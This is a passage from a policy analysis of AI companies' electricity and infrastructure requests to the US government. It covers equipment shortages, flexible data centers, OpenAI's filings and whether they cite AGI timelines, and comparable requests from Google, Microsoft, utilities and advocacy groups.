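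Solar power saves time but needs far more land and equipment than a gas plant. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a steady 2 GW load needs about 8 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to last through the night.

### What faster permits cannot fix

Anthropic stated that its schedule for gas plants left out the wait for turbines. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025) had reported that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had sold most of its turbines for 2026 and 2027 and was taking orders for 2028 and 2029. A developer that had not already reserved turbines would have struggled to finish a large plant by late 2028, even if it got its permits quickly.

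The wait has since grown. In July 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company expected to be "mostly sold out through '30" by the end of the year, according to Benzinga's *GE Vernova Says It's 'Mostly Sold Out' Through 2030* (2026). S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy, a competitor, has no free slots before its 2028 fiscal year.

Transformers are in similarly short supply. A 2025 survey by the research company Wood Mackenzie, cited by the law firm Foley, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. Those figures are close to Anthropic's three years. pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

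Besides loan guarantees for manufacturers, Anthropic proposed strategic reserves of transformers, circuit breakers and turbines. The government would promise to buy equipment whenever prices fell below a set level, which might persuade manufacturers to expand. But it would buy nothing while prices were high, so it could not build a reserve during a shortage. New factories also take years to ease a shortage. Power Magazine reports nearly $1.8 billion of announced investment in North American factories, yet Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of one common type of transformer to get worse.

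Anthropic also suggested cybersecurity standards for imported grid equipment and possible bans on products that failed them, which could lengthen the wait. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, so a strict rule might ban equipment that developers could not replace.

Anthropic recommended more apprenticeships for electricians and other construction workers, with help from colleges and employers. Apprentices do useful work while they train, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes about four years, so someone who started in 2025 would qualify around 2029.

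### Flexible data centers

Anthropic mentioned faster connections for flexible customers as one item in a list for utilities, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the idea deserved more attention. Utilities usually plan as if a data center will need full power at all times, including the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. If the data center can use less during those hours, it may be able to connect without waiting for new lines or power plants.

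*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much extra demand the existing American grid could serve this way. Utility Dive reports the result as 76 GW if new customers could cut their use by 0.25 percent over a year, and 126 GW at 1 percent. A 0.25 percent cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Even 76 GW is more than Anthropic's national total, but it is spread over 22 large grid regions, so it does not mean that any particular location can supply 2 GW.

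Brancucci and colleagues modeled 500-megawatt data centers at six possible sites served by one utility in PJM, the grid region that includes much of the mid-Atlantic. Each data center would accept some interruptions and arrange its own additional generating capacity. They found that such a data center could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual, and would have to use batteries or generators, or reduce computing, for only 40 to 70 hours a year.

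The time saved follows largely from the study's assumptions. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that a data center with a standard connection takes two years to build and that major grid upgrades take five to seven years, which gives a saving of three to five years. How rarely the grid would fall short is the more informative result. A 2 GW site is four times as large as the 500 MW sites they modeled, and may overload lines that could carry the smaller load.

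Engineers have shown at a small scale that AI computers can respond quickly enough. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) tested a 130-kilowatt cluster in London for five days. The cluster met more than 200 power targets, including a cut of about 30 percent within 40 seconds, while high-priority jobs kept running at nearly full speed. Many of the researchers work for Emerald AI, whose software controlled the cluster. A 2 GW site would be about 15,000 times as large, and the test used a mix of smaller jobs that the software could slow or postpone. With a single frontier training run, there would be fewer jobs to slow or postpone, although developers can pause training and resume from a saved copy.

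The benefits for the wider grid also vary by place. *To Defer or To Shift?* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) found that flexibility could reduce grid investment and operating costs by 3 to 21 percent, but that more flexibility did not always reduce the need for new power plants.

Flexibility could cut the hypothetical 2 GW site's time to connect to around two years without a federal order. It would not change the date for permits, because a data center that can reduce its demand still needs zoning approval and environmental permits.

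### On-site power and training across several sites

A developer can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own power plant. Anthropic doubted that anyone could build 5 GW of generation beside a data center by 2028, and noted that states generally require separate approval for such plants. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* supports Anthropic's doubt about scale. Meta and the AI company xAI had used hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power for the early stages of large sites, but in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

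Developers' plans have since grown. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that 165 GW of the proposed capacity is in the United States, but the turbine shortage limits how much of this companies can build. On-site gas therefore replaces the wait for a grid connection with a wait for turbines, except for developers that reserved turbines early or can use smaller engines.

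Splitting a training run over several places would remove the need for one enormous site. In the same article, Epoch AI designed a 10 GW run across 23 locations, each next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The method works as follows:

1. Every site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data, which takes about five seconds.
2. The sites exchange their proposed changes to the model over 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable, which takes less than a quarter of a second.
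3. Each site applies the combined changes and starts the next batch.

The exchange would add at most 5 percent to the training time, or five days in a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. A 2 GW run might need only three to seven such sites.

This weakens Anthropic's case for concentrating so much power in a few places, but it does less to shorten the schedule. Each site needs its own permits, and the cables need approval in several states. Even the smallest site in the design exceeds 200 megawatts, and according to Epoch AI, connection requests above that size take more than 55 months to process. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they could find enough power.

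### Environmental and state objections

An advance review of what data centers have in common cannot show how one project will affect a particular river or town. Agencies will learn less about each site the more they rely on such reviews or on exclusions. To address this, Anthropic recommended choosing previously developed land with few endangered species, wetlands or cultural sites. It also rejected China's approach to permits as a model for the United States.

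Air pollution is harder to deal with this way. Anthropic recommended locations with good air quality, where Clean Air Act permits are easier to obtain, but building there could bring new pollution. It also asked the Environmental Protection Agency to consider letting data centers run backup generators more often. Chacko (2026) reports in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* that turbine shortages have since pushed some developers toward engines that are faster to install but produce more emissions. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that connecting to the grid is cleaner and cheaper than building private gas plants.

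States and counties complain instead that federal land and DOE partnerships would take decisions away from them. On federal land, a county could no longer use zoning to block a project. NEPA review would become one of the main ways for residents to raise objections, and Anthropic also wanted to shorten that review. Anthropic replied that the government could choose places where few people would be affected, hold a public process for transmission proposals, and require grid connections only as a last resort. Those limits would depend on officials choosing to follow them.

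Anthropic also argued that federal approval of transmission lines would let the government charge developers for them instead of other electricity customers. Those charges would not cover the cost of additional power plants. Brancucci and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt of new data center demand with an ordinary connection adds $764 million to the cost of supplying the region, and that the data center's energy payments cover $329 million of this. If the data center accepts interruptions and pays for its own generating capacity, it covers nearly all of the cost. Anthropic's plan for federal sites is close to this arrangement, because developers would secure new power plants nearby, but its proposals for the rest of the country did not require such an arrangement.

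## Did OpenAI tie its power requests to an AGI date?

OpenAI did not tie its power requests to an AGI date. Between September 2024 and October 2025, it published or sent officials nine papers on AI infrastructure, none of which gives a year for AGI. Six mention 2030 as the year by which China wants to lead the world in AI. OpenAI based its case on competition with China, jobs and factories, and investment that might otherwise go abroad. Anthropic, by contrast, told the government that powerful AI might arrive as soon as late 2026.

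### The 5-gigawatt pitch

In September 2024, after a White House meeting on AI infrastructure, OpenAI gave Biden administration officials a document about data centers that would each draw 5 GW. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, linked the idea to the company's ambition to build AGI, meaning systems as intelligent as people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* reported a more modest case, that the company needed such sites to develop more advanced models and compete with China.

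OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) does not mention AGI. It mostly estimates what one 5 GW campus would do for the economies of twelve states. The campus would hold 2 million AI chips, cost $100 billion and employ 4,000 people once it opened. OpenAI wrote that it chose 5 GW from "computational demand trends for frontier AI models," but did not publish the trends. A source at the company told Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, that the 5 GW figure was "illustrative" (*Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*).

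The same document cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US data centers would need about 47 GW of additional capacity through 2030. Two months later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said at a think tank event that a recent OpenAI report had documented a need for "pretty close to 50 gigawatts" by 2030 (transcript in CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI*, 2024). This better-known 50 GW figure is almost certainly the Goldman Sachs estimate rounded up.

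OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reached 50 GW in different ways. Goldman Sachs forecast growth at data centers of every kind, including those that run websites and company software. Anthropic estimated how much power AI alone would need in 2028, starting from the size of a training run. The match is a coincidence and does not make either figure more reliable.

OpenAI came closest to linking AI capability and electricity to a date in a November 4, 2024, comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. OpenAI's *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* said that "economically transformative AI models" would use tens of gigawatts in the coming years and "may require 100 GW" by 2030. The 100 GW would be half the capacity OpenAI expected North America to add by then, and twice the figure Lehane gave nine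 days later.

This falls well short of a timeline argument. OpenAI did not define "economically transformative," and a system well short of AGI could meet the description, since the company was already comparing AI to electricity. It also gave no calculation for the 100 GW. The sentence appears in a list of problems with the power supply, and OpenAI did not use it to justify a deadline or repeat it in its later filings.

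### Waiting capital and the year 2030

OpenAI's infrastructure blueprint of November 13, 2024, does not mention AGI or give a figure for AI's power demand. Its largest numbers describe projects waiting to connect to the grid, including about 700 GW of solar power. OpenAI argued for urgency by pointing to China, which it described as "fixated on seizing the lead by 2030."

In its September document, OpenAI supported that date with a link to a news story from July 2017, when the Chinese government published its national AI plan, more than five years before ChatGPT was released. Nobody derived the Chinese target from a forecast of when AGI would arrive or how much electricity it would take, though the target may still be a good reason for American officials to pay attention.

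OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (January 2025), also gives no date for AGI. The nearest thing to a forecast is a remark from an essay by chief executive Sam Altman that AI will "soon" help our children do things we can't. OpenAI's main argument for speed was financial. It wrote that $175 billion in global funds was "awaiting investment in AI projects" and would go to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it.

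OpenAI's sources arrived at the $175 billion by adding up uncommitted money in infrastructure funds that invest in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities, according to a footnote in the September document. Fund managers could put that money into AI data centers, but also into water pipes or mobile phone towers. OpenAI at first accurately described it as infrastructure money "waiting to be committed," and only later as money waiting for AI. The choice between America and China is also too narrow, because the managers could invest in other countries, such as Spain.

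The $175 billion would not pay for two of the 5 GW campuses OpenAI proposed, even if all of it went to AI. OpenAI acknowledged in its Economic Blueprint that private markets "may not be enough" to pay for the infrastructure, so it asked for federal financial support as well as faster permits.

### The three scaling principles

OpenAI made its strongest statements about AGI in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. In the cover letter, Lehane (2025) wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence," and described three principles of AI progress. These principles are the only technical argument in OpenAI's policy papers for why more computing should produce better AI, so if the company had an argument linking AGI to the amount of power it requested, it should appear there.

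**Intelligence and resources.** According to the first principle, the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ *k* × log(resources)

In a logarithmic relationship, each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Suppose that factor is ten and a developer starts with a training run drawing 150 megawatts. The next step would take 1.5 gigawatts, and the one after that 15 gigawatts. Better chips or data would lower those numbers.

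An official couldn't turn this into a power forecast without knowing the constant *k*, how efficient future chips will be, and where AGI falls on the scale. OpenAI supplied none of these. The country might already have enough electricity if AGI were one step away, but no plausible building program would be enough if it were four steps away.

OpenAI added that it believed the economic value of steadily increasing intelligence was "super-exponential." Under the first principle, the cost of each further step grows exponentially. If the value grows faster than the cost, each step is a better investment than the last, however expensive it becomes. This argument supports spending more at any level of spending, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to plan for 50 GW or 500 GW. OpenAI offered no evidence for the argument in the filing.

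OpenAI's second principle is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Its example is a 150-fold fall in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, which would have cut prices only about 30-fold in 18 months.

This raises demand for electricity only if the number of tasks grows faster than the electricity needed for each one falls. If the electricity per task falls tenfold, total power use doubles when people do twenty times as many tasks and halves when they do five times as many. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the number of ChatGPT messages was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the number grows about 2.8-fold in a year. If the electricity per message had fallen tenfold over the same year, ChatGPT's total power use would have dropped by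 more than 70 percent.

That did not happen, partly because people moved to newer models that do more computing for each answer. Price is also an imperfect guide to electricity use, since it includes the cost of chips and the company's margin. Still, the shift to newer models means that power demand grows because customers want more capable models and give them harder tasks, and the second principle does not predict how quickly that will happen.

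In its third principle, on the speed of progress, OpenAI wrote that computers once took about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark (a standard test), then five, and now take one to two. It saw no reason for this trend to stop.

This is the closest of the three to a forecast of AGI, but the trend has no endpoint, so it doesn't show whether AGI was due in 2027 or 2037. Each benchmark measures a particular skill, and researchers now tend to design new ones around tasks that current models can almost do, which shortens the time it takes to beat them. The trend also doesn't involve electricity.

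Together, the principles give reason to expect AI to improve as companies spend more on it. They do not imply how much power the country would need or by when, and OpenAI did not claim that they did. Its March submission contains no gigawatt figure.

### What OpenAI asked for

Most of OpenAI's infrastructure requests had already appeared in the 2024 blueprint, and the company repeated them with additions over the following year.

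**AI Economic Zones** would be areas where federal, state and local governments agreed to approve power plants and data centers quickly. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested new categorical exclusions from federal environmental review, including a national security waiver, along with tax incentives for investors. States that subsidized projects could require companies to give some of their computing power to public universities in return. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) extended the zones to substations and transmission lines and proposed that the zones help pay for schools and emergency services. A zone would address the divided authority that Anthropic tried to avoid by building on federal land, but only where a state and county chose to take part.

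**A National Transmission Highway Act** would provide authority and money for power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines. OpenAI modeled the name on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. It wanted Congress to fix what it called the "three Ps" of planning, permitting and paying. The question of who pays often causes the longest disputes, because a line that crosses three states may mostly benefit customers in one. OpenAI did not estimate the program's cost.

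**Purchase commitments and credit support** would make it cheaper to borrow for construction. A bank that lends billions of dollars for a data center wants to know that someone will pay to use it. A long federal contract for part of the computing power would give the developer a reliable customer to show the bank. Lehane explained "government backstops" this way at the 2024 event, adding that the government needed the computing power anyway. With a loan guarantee, the government instead promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. This costs taxpayers a great deal if projects fail, but little otherwise.

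OpenAI proposed several versions of federal loans and purchase commitments. In its May 2025 reply to the Department of Energy, it suggested an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would combine money from several agencies into a single loan program (Park, 2025). In its June paper, it proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, under which the government would sign long-term contracts for computing power.

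**Priority orders** would use Title I of the Defense Production Act, the part of the law that Anthropic had considered using to require grid connections. OpenAI wanted suppliers to fill data centers' orders for gas and steam turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear before other customers' orders. By September it had added batteries, backup generators, electrical steel and solar equipment to the list.

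Giving data centers priority for turbines makes utilities and factories wait longer, without increasing the number of turbines produced. In October OpenAI also suggested using Title III of the act, which lets the government pay for new production. That would address the shortage itself, though more slowly.

In return, OpenAI committed in September 2025 to working with utilities to cut its electricity use during peak demand, and said it was designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. It asked regulators to connect data centers faster if the centers could reduce their use in this way, and in October it welcomed the Energy Department's proposal to FERC on the same subject.

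Several of these requests do not fit a 2030 deadline, let alone an earlier one for AGI. OpenAI wrote that transmission lines can take ten years or more, and in October it cited Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a Midwestern line that took 13. Unless the new law drastically shortened that time, lines planned after Congress passed it would open in the mid-2030s. Most of the small modular reactors and fusion plants that OpenAI wanted the government to support would also arrive after 2030. These requests make more sense as part of a long program of industrial investment, which is how OpenAI usually described them. Its papers use the word "reindustrialization" far more often than "AGI".

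### The "electron gap"

In September 2025 OpenAI began comparing the power plants that China and the United States were building. In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and called the difference an "electron gap." OpenAI asked the government to set a target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* reported that the company wanted the target to start in 2026.

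The comparison overstates the gap in usable energy because much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum output. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country added about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind in 2024, together more than four-fifths of the 429 GW. OpenAI did not break its totals down by type of plant.

A rough calculation shows the effect. Assume that Chinese solar panels average 15 percent of their capacity, wind turbines 25 percent, and everything else 50 percent:

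- 277 GW of solar produces about 42 GW on average.
- 80 GW of wind produces 20 GW.
- The remaining 72 GW produces 36 GW.

The total is about 98 GW, less than a quarter of the headline figure.

The American figure is also smaller when measured by average output. Most of what US developers built in 2024 was also solar, about 30 GW by the US Energy Information Administration's count, and another 10 GW or so was batteries, which store energy but do not generate it. If American panels average 25 percent of their capacity and the other new plants 40 percent, the 51 GW produces about 12 GW on average. The gap between the countries therefore falls from 378 GW of capacity to about 86 GW of average output, so OpenAI's numbers exaggerate the amount of usable energy. But China still added roughly eight times as much as the United States on either measure.

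The letter also gives the American contribution as "51 GW, or 12%," just after describing China's share of global growth. The 12 percent cannot be correct as a share of the world's new capacity, because the whole world would then have added 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added by itself. Since 51 GW is 12 percent of 429 GW, OpenAI may have compared the United States with China and presented the result as a share of the world. Alternatively, the percentage may describe growth in electricity use rather than in capacity.

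New power plants are only one part of AI capacity. China's new plants also supply steelworks, electric cars and air conditioners, and its AI companies have had trouble getting advanced chips. OpenAI also listed chips, data and talent as necessary, but it compared the United States and China only on electricity, where China has the clearest advantage.

The target of 100 GW a year is nearly double the capacity the United States built in 2024. OpenAI wrote that the target would also cover ordinary growth in demand and replace power plants that close, so it is not an estimate of what AI needs. Stargate, OpenAI's main US data center project, aimed for 10 GW in total. The company did not show how it arrived at 100 GW or say what kind of plants it had in mind. For data centers that run day and night, the mix of plants matters as much as the total, because 100 GW of solar panels might average 25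 GW, while the same capacity in gas plants running most of the time might average 80 GW.

To help pay for the buildout, OpenAI asked the government to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit that Congress created in 2022 for semiconductor factories. It wanted the credit to also cover transformers and the steel in them, AI servers, and AI data centers. Including data centers would be by far the most valuable change for OpenAI. The credit is worth 35 percent of eligible investment from 2026. A newsletter from The Information put the cost of a 1 GW site at about $50 billion, so if the whole cost qualified, the government would give up $17.5 billion in tax for each gigawatt, or $175 billion for Stargate's 10 GW.

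The letter mentions AGI only in statements of the company's mission. As in March, the only deadline is China's.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she wanted a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" for loans for the company's infrastructure, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. Critics took this to mean that taxpayers would have to cover OpenAI's debts if its plans failed.

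Friar withdrew the remark that night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as writing that the company was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point." The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." Hours later Altman posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

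Sacks said that if one AI company failed, others would take its place, and that the government's job was to make permits and power generation easier, according to Storyboard18. On November 7, administration officials speaking anonymously took the same position, saying they were not considering a backstop and had no plans to (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

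Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written. The company had used the word "backstops" in the 2024 blueprint and the Economic Blueprint. In May 2025 it asked the Energy Department for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost-sharing for AI data centers, on and off federal land. This support was meant to help "newer entrants," a group that plainly included OpenAI. In September it asked for loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips, which are the most expensive part of a data center.

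On a narrower reading, Altman was right. OpenAI had never asked in these papers for a guarantee on its own named projects, and the loan guarantees in the October letter were for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers and cables. A purchase commitment also differs from a bailout, because the government receives computing power for its money. But many of these measures, like a guarantee, move some of the risk from investors to the government, and a lender would value them for that reason.

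Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser to ask whether officials had discussed a backstop with OpenAI. Her letter contrasted the denials with the company's written requests for tax credits and loans (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Warren was right about the tax credit, which OpenAI had explicitly asked Congress to extend to data centers. She was less accurate about the Defense Production Act, describing OpenAI as seeking loan guarantees or grants that could support its data center investments. In October, the company had proposed that money for its suppliers.

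Some commentators thought the argument over a bailout was misplaced. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that technology companies fail all the time without endangering the economy the way bank failures do. Warren worried that OpenAI might become an exception by borrowing heavily and tying other large companies to its success.

OpenAI later got this kind of support from Nvidia, which had an obvious reason to take a risk that the administration had refused, since it sells the chips. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee US$250 billion for a 10 GW project in Ohio, with a first phase due by 2028. In August, Nvidia announced a guarantee of $105 billion. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News'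 *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief later said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and chip purchases were under way.

### Altman's dates

The table sets out what each of the nine papers contains.

| Paper | AGI | Years given | Power figure | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pitch, September 2024 | Not mentioned | 2030, for China's goal and US data center growth | 5 GW for one campus; 47 GW nationally | Support for new power and data centers |
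| NTIA comment, November 2024 | Not mentioned; refers to "economically transformative" models | 2030, for AI's power needs | 100 GW | Grants, incentives and simpler rules |
| Infrastructure blueprint, November 2024 | Not mentioned | 2030, for China's goal | None for AI demand | Economic zones, transmission act, backstops |
| Economic Blueprint, January 2025 | No date | None for AGI | None | Economic zones, transmission spending, backstops |
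| AI Action Plan submission, March 2025 | The sector "approaches" it | 2030, for China's goal | None | The same, plus priority orders for equipment |
| Reply to DOE, May 2025 | Not mentioned | 2030, for China's goal | None | Fast permits, loans, purchase guarantees |
| Ideas paper, June 2025 | Not mentioned | 2030, for China's goal | None | Federal computing contracts, economic zones |
| *Electrons Are Destiny*, September 2025 | Not mentioned | 2050, for doubling US transmission | 429 GW added in China | Loan guarantees for chips, priority orders |
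| Letter to OSTP, October 2025 | Mission statement only | 2030, for China's goal | 100 GW a year, for all uses | Wider tax credit, loans for manufacturers |

Altman was more willing to give dates in public. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days would end in early 2030, and three thousand in late 2032. Five of OpenAI's nine papers cite this essay, but none of the five mentions the forecast. Two quote Altman's line that the path to the new age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will," and two others repeat his remark about what our children will be able to do.

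In January 2025, about a week before the Economic Blueprint came out, Altman wrote in another essay, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. On October 28, the day after the company sent its letter about the electron gap, he announced two internal goals: an automated, intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The letter did not argue that the United States needed a great deal of power by 2028, though an official who read about both the letter and the goals that week could have concluded this. The letter's target of 100 GW a year had no end date and does not follow from a need for power by 2028.

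Altman did not rely on AGI when discussing electricity with employees, either. In 2025 he told them he wanted OpenAI to have 250 GW of computing capacity within about eight years, up from the 2.4 GW it expected at the end of that year. According to The Information, the reason he gave was "a compute competition against better-resourced companies." At $50 billion per gigawatt, the plan would cost $12.5 trillion.

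By late 2026 OpenAI was also addressing the effect of data centers on nearby residents. On November 5 it promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates, and proposed rules to protect residents near any company's sites (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). The wording may exclude data centers that OpenAI rents, which had provided most of its computing power until then.

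## Did Google, Microsoft, Meta and others need AGI to ask for the same things?

A company did not need to forecast AGI to ask for most of what Anthropic and OpenAI wanted on permits and transmission. In March 2025, Google, the electric utilities and a nonprofit that favors light regulation all asked the White House to make power infrastructure quicker to build and connect, and none of them gave a date for AGI. Microsoft and Amazon made similar requests, according to press summaries of their filings. A forecast might still lead a company to ask for more power or an earlier deadline.

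### Who answered the request

Most of the 10,068 responses in the archive have nothing to do with electricity, so it is less useful for comparison than its size suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to sort the responses, and its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that about 93 percent came from individuals and that about 95 percent of those concerned copyright. IFP counted 721 responses from organizations, which it considered the most likely to contain substantive ideas.

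IFP's list contains 4,784 recommendations, and 1,129 of them, nearly a quarter, concern infrastructure. That category includes chip factories, robotics and computing for universities, so the number about electricity must be smaller. Common themes include leasing federal land for data centers, expanding categorical exclusions under NEPA, reforming interconnection and using federal powers to speed up high-voltage lines. IFP published the list in April 2025, nearly three months before Anthropic's July report proposed the same kinds of measures in more detail.

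The Center for a New American Security made a proposal similar to OpenAI's economic zones. According to Just Security, it called for special zones for data centers and transmission lines, with tax incentives and partial exemptions from NEPA.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since OSTP had asked about data centers and energy, and respondents could have opinions on both without a theory of AI progress.

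### Google mentioned AGI, but not for electricity

Google is a good test case because it competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI and, like them, raised AGI with the government. Google's response to the RFI (2025) lists "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" among the advances that call for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. The mention is on page 10, in a passage about technical standards, alongside requests for government testing of the most capable models and for security protocols. Google gave no date for AGI.

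In the two-paragraph energy section on page 3, Google described a potential shortage of new energy supply as "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. Its reason was that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months, and it expected the computing needed for inference to grow by orders of magnitude.

Doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, which is almost exactly the growth rate that EPRI and Epoch AI used to forecast the power needs of training runs. Google therefore started from much the same trend as Anthropic. It then turned to permits and power lines without discussing what the resulting models could do.

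Google's only power figure was a projection that AI data center demand would rise by nearly 40 GW worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It came from a March 2024 SemiAnalysis article that was already a year old when Google cited it. The projection now looks too high, since EPRI put worldwide AI capacity at about 10 GW in 2025. Google used the figure to illustrate the problem and did not propose a target.

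The requests were general. Google wanted reform of permits and transmission, better planning of the electricity system, closer links between regional grids and more training for construction trades. It wanted federal and state governments to share the risk of investing in advanced power generation and in equipment that gets more out of the existing grid. It also asked for incentives for utilities to use their existing infrastructure more efficiently. Utilities usually earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason to avoid building.

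In the energy section, Google did not name a law to change or a deadline to meet, or ask for federal land. It argued for action on the grounds of international rivalry: "We are in a global AI competition, and policy decisions will determine the outcome."

### The cloud companies

Microsoft asked for a stronger grid and faster federal permits for data centers and energy projects, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), which saw a summary of the filing. Microsoft also wanted more critical grid components made in the US, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*.

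Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the company's case more fully to the Senate Commerce Committee in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He asked for predictable timelines for federal permits, standard procedures and a single lead agency for each project. His written testimony does not mention AGI, a date for advanced AI or a number of gigawatts.

Smith compared AI to electricity and argued that the countries that gain most from such a technology are often those that use it most widely, rather than those that invent it. On this view, how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI over the following decades matters more than who builds the first very powerful system, or when. This is close to the opposite of a timeline argument, but it led Microsoft to the same request for faster permits.

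Smith also had reasons that did not depend on AI. He described American infrastructure as 50 years old and expected new factories and wider use of electricity to strain it as well. He thought a shortage of skilled workers might be the biggest obstacle to building data centers, and estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade. Training over ten years would do little to help a company that expected powerful AI in 2027.

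Amazon wanted the government to streamline nuclear power projects and transmission upgrades, PYMNTS reports. Like Microsoft and Google, Amazon rents computing power to other businesses, which need it for websites, storage and company software. When the Action Plan came out in July, Amazon wrote that it had invested more than $156 billion in data center infrastructure and supply chains since 2011. Most of its customers in those years used computing power for work that did not depend on AGI.

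Meta's filing mostly argued for open models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *America crafts an AI action plan* in the technology newsletter Platformer. Meta gave Platformer a copy of the filing. PYMNTS lists four requests from Meta, and none concerns energy.

Meta, Amazon and Google do belong to the Data Center Coalition, a lobbying group that filed its own response. Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules in the Development of Data Centers* reports that the coalition asked for:

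- federal land for data centers and the power plants that serve them
- support for on-site power generation from fossil fuels
- an overhaul of NEPA and faster water permits
- a cut in the time allowed for suing agencies over energy permits, from six years to five months

The time limit for lawsuits matters because lenders are wary of a project while a court could still overturn its permits. It also matters to opponents, who may not learn within five months how a project will affect their water or air. A company could support detailed changes like these through the coalition without putting them in its own filing.

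None of these press accounts reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or the coalition mentioned AGI. But a short summary could easily leave out a sentence like Google's, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about Google.

### Utilities and the one-year connection

Electric utilities are a better comparison than technology companies, which might have expected AGI soon and chosen not to write about it. Utilities are much less likely to have done that. The Edison Electric Institute (2025), which represents all US investor-owned electric companies, did not mention AGI but asked for faster grid connections for new power plants that serve data centers. It also asked for grants, loan guarantees and tax credits for power generation and transmission, and for more support for large nuclear plants.

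The institute based its case on forecasts of electricity demand. It cited grid planners, who had nearly doubled their forecast of five-year growth from 2.6 to 4.7 percent, and a 2024 EPRI estimate that data centers could use up to 9.1 percent of US electricity by 2030, compared with about 4 percent at the time. The country generates roughly 4,300 terawatt-hours a year, so data centers of every kind would together draw an average of about 45 GW at 9.1 percent.

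Utilities have an interest in this because their profits grow when they build more. The institute also asked FERC to reconsider a 2011 decision that opened some transmission projects to competitive bidding. It argued that bidding adds delay. That may be true, but ending bidding would also protect existing utilities from competitors.

The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, proposed the most ambitious timetable. Its comment on the RFI called for new power plants and new large customers to get approval and a grid connection within one year (Chilson and Smith, 2025). Anthropic hoped its own reforms would cut the wait to two or three years.

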